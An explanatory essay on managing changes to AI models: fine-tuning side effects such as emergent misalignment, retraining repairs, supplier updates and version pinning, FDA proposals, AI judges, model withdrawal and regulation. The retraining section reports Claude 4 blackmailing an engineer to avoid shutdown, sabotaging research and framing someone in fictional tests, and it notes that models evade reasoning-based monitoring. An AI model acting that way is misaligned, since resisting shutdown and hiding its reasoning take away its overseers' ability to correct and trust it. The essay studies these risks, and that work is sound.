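The best evidence against change plans for general models comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised dataset. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaw. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model almost never did. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, and it disappeared when the examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a class.

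A plan that listed this change as "training on code" and tested only the model's code would have missed its worst effects. Even a test for misbehaviour might not show what kind of misbehaviour the change caused. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause the effect, used harmless datasets as controls, and checked for eight kinds of misbehaviour. Two models with the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. A gate that set a limit on the overall rate would treat them as equally safe.

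The effect may be harder to produce reliably than it first seemed. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it but found that it was highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little corrective training quickly reverses the damage. But when they put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective training, most of that quick recovery vanished once they controlled for response length. This weakens the evidence that a little corrective training is enough to repair a model.

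Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and found they could use it to predict how well aligned the answers to individual questions would be afterwards. A developer might use this method to choose which questions to check most carefully, but would still have to come up with the questions itself.

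Most of this work uses data designed to be harmful, which a bank fine-tuning a model on its own letters would not use. But Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data also weakened models' refusal of harmful requests, though less than malicious data did. Those models are old now, but the finding is still a good reason for the bank to rerun safety tests after fine-tuning, as well as testing its letters.

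### Repairing behaviour by retraining

Developers also retrain models to remove bad behaviour. One serious case was Anthropic's Claude 4, which in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several repairs on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios, which tested for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

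| Added training | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| The same, with the assistant reasoning about its ethics | about 30 | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1% |

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in situations very similar to the test hardly worked, though it was the obvious repair. Examples that included the reasons for the behavior worked much better. The most efficient repair used examples that didn't resemble the test at all, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

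The test scores were also a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without much reducing it. If a model failed the acceptance gate in a change plan and its developer then trained it on similar cases, it would probably pass the next time, but the pass would be very little evidence that it behaved better elsewhere.

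The advice data did better on a broad audit as well as on the test. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents survived a later round of training, but that round was aimed at harmlessness, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would survive months of training on code.

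Later work by Anthropic has the same gap. Anthropic had AI agents devise and test repairs for ten alignment failures and reported early positive results, but did not test whether the gains lasted through the extensive further training on other tasks that frontier models normally get. An operator who accepted a repaired model in May would therefore need to repeat the audit on the version released in July.

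Jack Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability research, was less encouraging in December. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is fairly consistent with the May results. Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carry over further than direct training does, but they worked mostly with Anthropic's smaller models and accept that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

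When a frontier model starts to misbehave, the evidence therefore favours rolling back to an earlier version, if a sound one exists, and then retraining. Developers should judge the repair on audits that were not used to design it.

### Building on a supplier's model

A hospital or bank that uses a frontier model usually doesn't control it. Suppose the hospital group buys a tool that drafts discharge notes, and the toolmaker built it on another company's general model. That company can change the model for reasons unrelated to discharge notes, and neither the toolmaker nor the hospitals will have reviewed the new version.

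An update can break such a product without making the model worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of its coding answers that would run without editing fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. A person could ignore the marks, but software that ran the answer directly would fail.

Suppliers reduce this problem by offering dated versions. A product that requests a dated version, a practice called pinning, keeps getting the same weights until the supplier retires that version. One that requests the model by its general name may get a new version at any time. Pinning doesn't stop changes to the software and settings around the model, so it would not have prevented the three faults there that degraded Claude's answers in August 2025.

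Pinning also ends when the supplier retires the version. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. The hospitals' six-week silent check would just fit within 60 days, but if the replacement failed, they would have less than three weeks to find another. If the maker needed a new FDA submission that took six months, as in the earlier example, the old model would be gone long before the agency decided. The hospitals would then be unable to roll back and would have to choose between an unreviewed tool and no tool.

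The maker could avoid this by running a model with published weights on its own computers, since no supplier can alter or retire that copy. It would have to accept a somewhat less capable model and handle security itself. Otherwise it can negotiate a longer notice period, and the hospitals can make sure staff can write notes unaided. Banks have the same problem with less official advice, because the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI.

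### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA has begun to consider these questions for medical devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which was open for comment until 19 October. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance, proposes no change of policy and doesn't settle whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

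The FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. It has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use some AI, but none that uses generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, mentions a December 2025 clearance for a tool from the company UpDoc that uses a language model. The two accounts may differ only over what counts as a generative AI device, since Innolitics describes UpDoc's tool as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol.

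According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises three ways a generative device can change after release: the manufacturer can modify it deliberately, the model can evolve passively, or the outside company that supplies the model can update it. Prompts, safety filters and the method of looking up documents can change too. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the agency is considering responses ranging from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

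Under the paper's approach, the tests a device passed before approval would become a baseline, and the manufacturer would repeat them after a change. This resembles the comparison with the original version in a PCCP. The FDA mentions PCCPs as one way to manage changes but accepts that changes to generative devices may be hard to specify fully in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). A supplier's update is the hardest to specify, because the manufacturer may not know that it is coming or what it will change.

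The FDA would still hold the manufacturer responsible. The manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, not just the general model inside it, and the agency asks how contracts and technical controls could help manufacturers detect a supplier's changes (summarised in Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Model developers could also voluntarily give the FDA confidential files on a model's design, known failures and arrangements for announcing updates. But the FDA notes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", so manufacturers may get more from their contracts with developers than from these files.

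The FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before approval tests only one version of a model and can bankrupt a small company. Both points are true, but monitoring finds a fault only after patients have been exposed to it, and Innolitics has an interest here because its clients would save money. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the FDA has raised the idea before but has been reluctant to apply it. More fundamentally, Lenz points out that the paper asks for acceptance criteria but doesn't discuss how a manufacturer should derive them for a device whose answers vary.

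It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. According to MedTech Dive, hospitals and medical groups told the FDA in earlier comments that manufacturers should do it and that many hospitals lack the resources. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also sees it as the vendors' responsibility but said that in her experience "that's not always happening".

A device maker can check for an unannounced change of model by running the same cases through the device every night, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. Suppose the maker of the discharge-note tool reruns 200 cases, and 2% of the notes normally leave out when to seek emergency care. If an update raised that to 5%, the count would go from about 4 to 10, which is hard to overlook. A rise to 3% would bring the count to only about 6, which could easily be chance on any one night, but over 10,000 notes a month it would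 leave 100 more patients without the instruction.

### AI systems as judges of updates

Somebody has to read those 200 notes every night, and manufacturers increasingly give that work to another AI model, called an AI judge. The FDA is open to this, but it would expect a judge to be as independent of the manufacturer and the model's developer as a human expert would be.

The main danger is that when a team keeps whichever version the judge scores highest, the judge shapes the product as well as measuring it, and the errors it overlooks can become more common (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*). Missing instructions are a likely example. Across eight designs, judges were little better than chance at distinguishing a complete note from one with a fact removed, although they were good at spotting added or changed facts.

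High agreement with doctors can hide a judge's failure to catch unsafe notes. Suppose doctors find 5 unsafe notes among 100. A judge that passes all 5 and rejects 5 safe ones still agrees with the doctors on 90 notes.

Judges are also easy to change by accident. In an audit of three commercial note-writing tools, a new instruction to the judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%, with the same notes and the same model. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore treat any supplier update to the judge's model as a new judge, even if the product's name stays the same. If the note-writing tool and its judge both ran on the same supplier's model, one update could change both, and steady scores would not show that the tool was still performing as before. Keeping the judge pinned while the tool changes avoids this problem for as long as the pinned version remains available.

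They propose letting a judge nominate an update but not approve it. Independent assessors would compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which, using cases not used in development and criteria set beforehand. The team would also set rollback criteria in advance and follow them if clinical performance fell, even if the judge's scores rose. Nobody has yet tested these proposals, and much of the research behind them is recent and unreviewed. They would also bring back some of the expensive human reading that judges were supposed to replace, which seems justified for a change that reaches thousands of patients.

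If a judge had been blocking unsafe notes or sending urgent ones to a doctor, switching it off would remove a safeguard, so the hospitals would first have to check that something else would catch those notes.

### Withdrawing a frontier model

A developer that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it for everyone at once, but not if it has published the weights, because anyone may have copied them. The developer can release a corrected version but can't make people install it or delete the old one. Any rollback or halt therefore has to happen before publication, so the acceptance gate should be stricter for published weights.

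Even when withdrawal is technically easy, users may resist it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to the older model's manner. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and OpenAI didn't retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

OpenAI was replacing an old product, not responding to a danger, so the episode doesn't show that it would have given in to complaints over a serious safety fault. But users can't always tell a routine replacement from a safety withdrawal. People who liked the flattering version of April 2025 would have had the same complaint when OpenAI withdrew it. A frontier developer that withdraws a model has to disappoint millions of customers who can switch to competitors, whereas a hospital that halts its sepsis alert has to persuade a committee and some nurses.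 Developers can make withdrawal easier by giving notice where safety allows it and by stating in advance what would make them act without notice.

### Rules on modified frontier models

Current rules call for developers to reassess and disclose changes more than to get approval for them. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Developers that sign the chapter must report on a model's serious risks before release and update the report if they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold, for instance after further training. If the risks become unacceptable, the developer must take steps that can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. This is closer to a duty to halt than anything in a PCCP, although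 the developer is the first to judge which risks are acceptable.

The rules for companies that modify someone else's model are looser. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company generally takes on the duties of a model provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Training on the 6,000 examples of insecure code would use far less. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed.

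California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Large developers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks in the report, and explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. The law doesn't require approval, a comparison with the previous version or a plan for restoring it. It mainly addresses disasters such as mass deaths, so an update that made a bank's letters misleading would fall outside its main focus.

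Developers' safety frameworks focus on dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards before the company releases a model with a high level of such ability, and it also covers updates that unexpectedly cause a jump in ability. Anthropic's 2025 policy went further by promising to withdraw a model and substitute a less capable one if the model turned out to need safeguards that the company couldn't provide even temporarily. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the promise is better evidence of what a developer can commit to than of what Anthropic would do today. The promise also dealt only with models that were too capable, so a model that had become less reliable, or subtly worse for one group of users, would not have triggered it.

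### A waiting period before a new model helps build the next

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a waiting period that would apply before anything had gone wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggests that after training a new frontier model, a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using it for its own AI research. The wait is meant to stop a loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor faster than people can check the results. His other principles for legislation include risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training.

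Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. As worded, the pledge covers only research to improve future models' capabilities, so it wouldn't stop the company from releasing the model to customers during the wait.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested waiting periods in a published forecasting model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down might gain a year or two. The 126-day figure depends on one forecasting model and its assumptions, but the reason for the small effect would hold in most others.

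Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous levels of ability. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks.

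Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects to the whole approach. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, longer than the United States' lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. In Lifland's view, the best course would be to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

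These objections are strong if the wait is meant to slow research. They matter less if it is meant to give time to examine the new model, as a hospital does when it runs a retrained alert silently. The previous model is then available as a fallback, and it is an advantage that the wait hardly slows research. For this purpose 60 days is clearly better than 14, since the hospitals needed six weeks to check a single alert with one measurable task.

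How much evaluators gain from the time would depend on their tests, and some of those are getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators who rely on reading a model's reasoning could spend 60 days on a newer model and learn less than they would have from an older one.

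The proposal also leaves open what a company should do if the wait ends without an answer. Under the stricter view of a halt, the model would stay out of use until somebody had shown it was safe, but under a fixed waiting period, the company could start using it on day 61 unless somebody had found a fault. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. A hospital committee would want to know beforehand what evidence would change the company's mind and who else could examine it.
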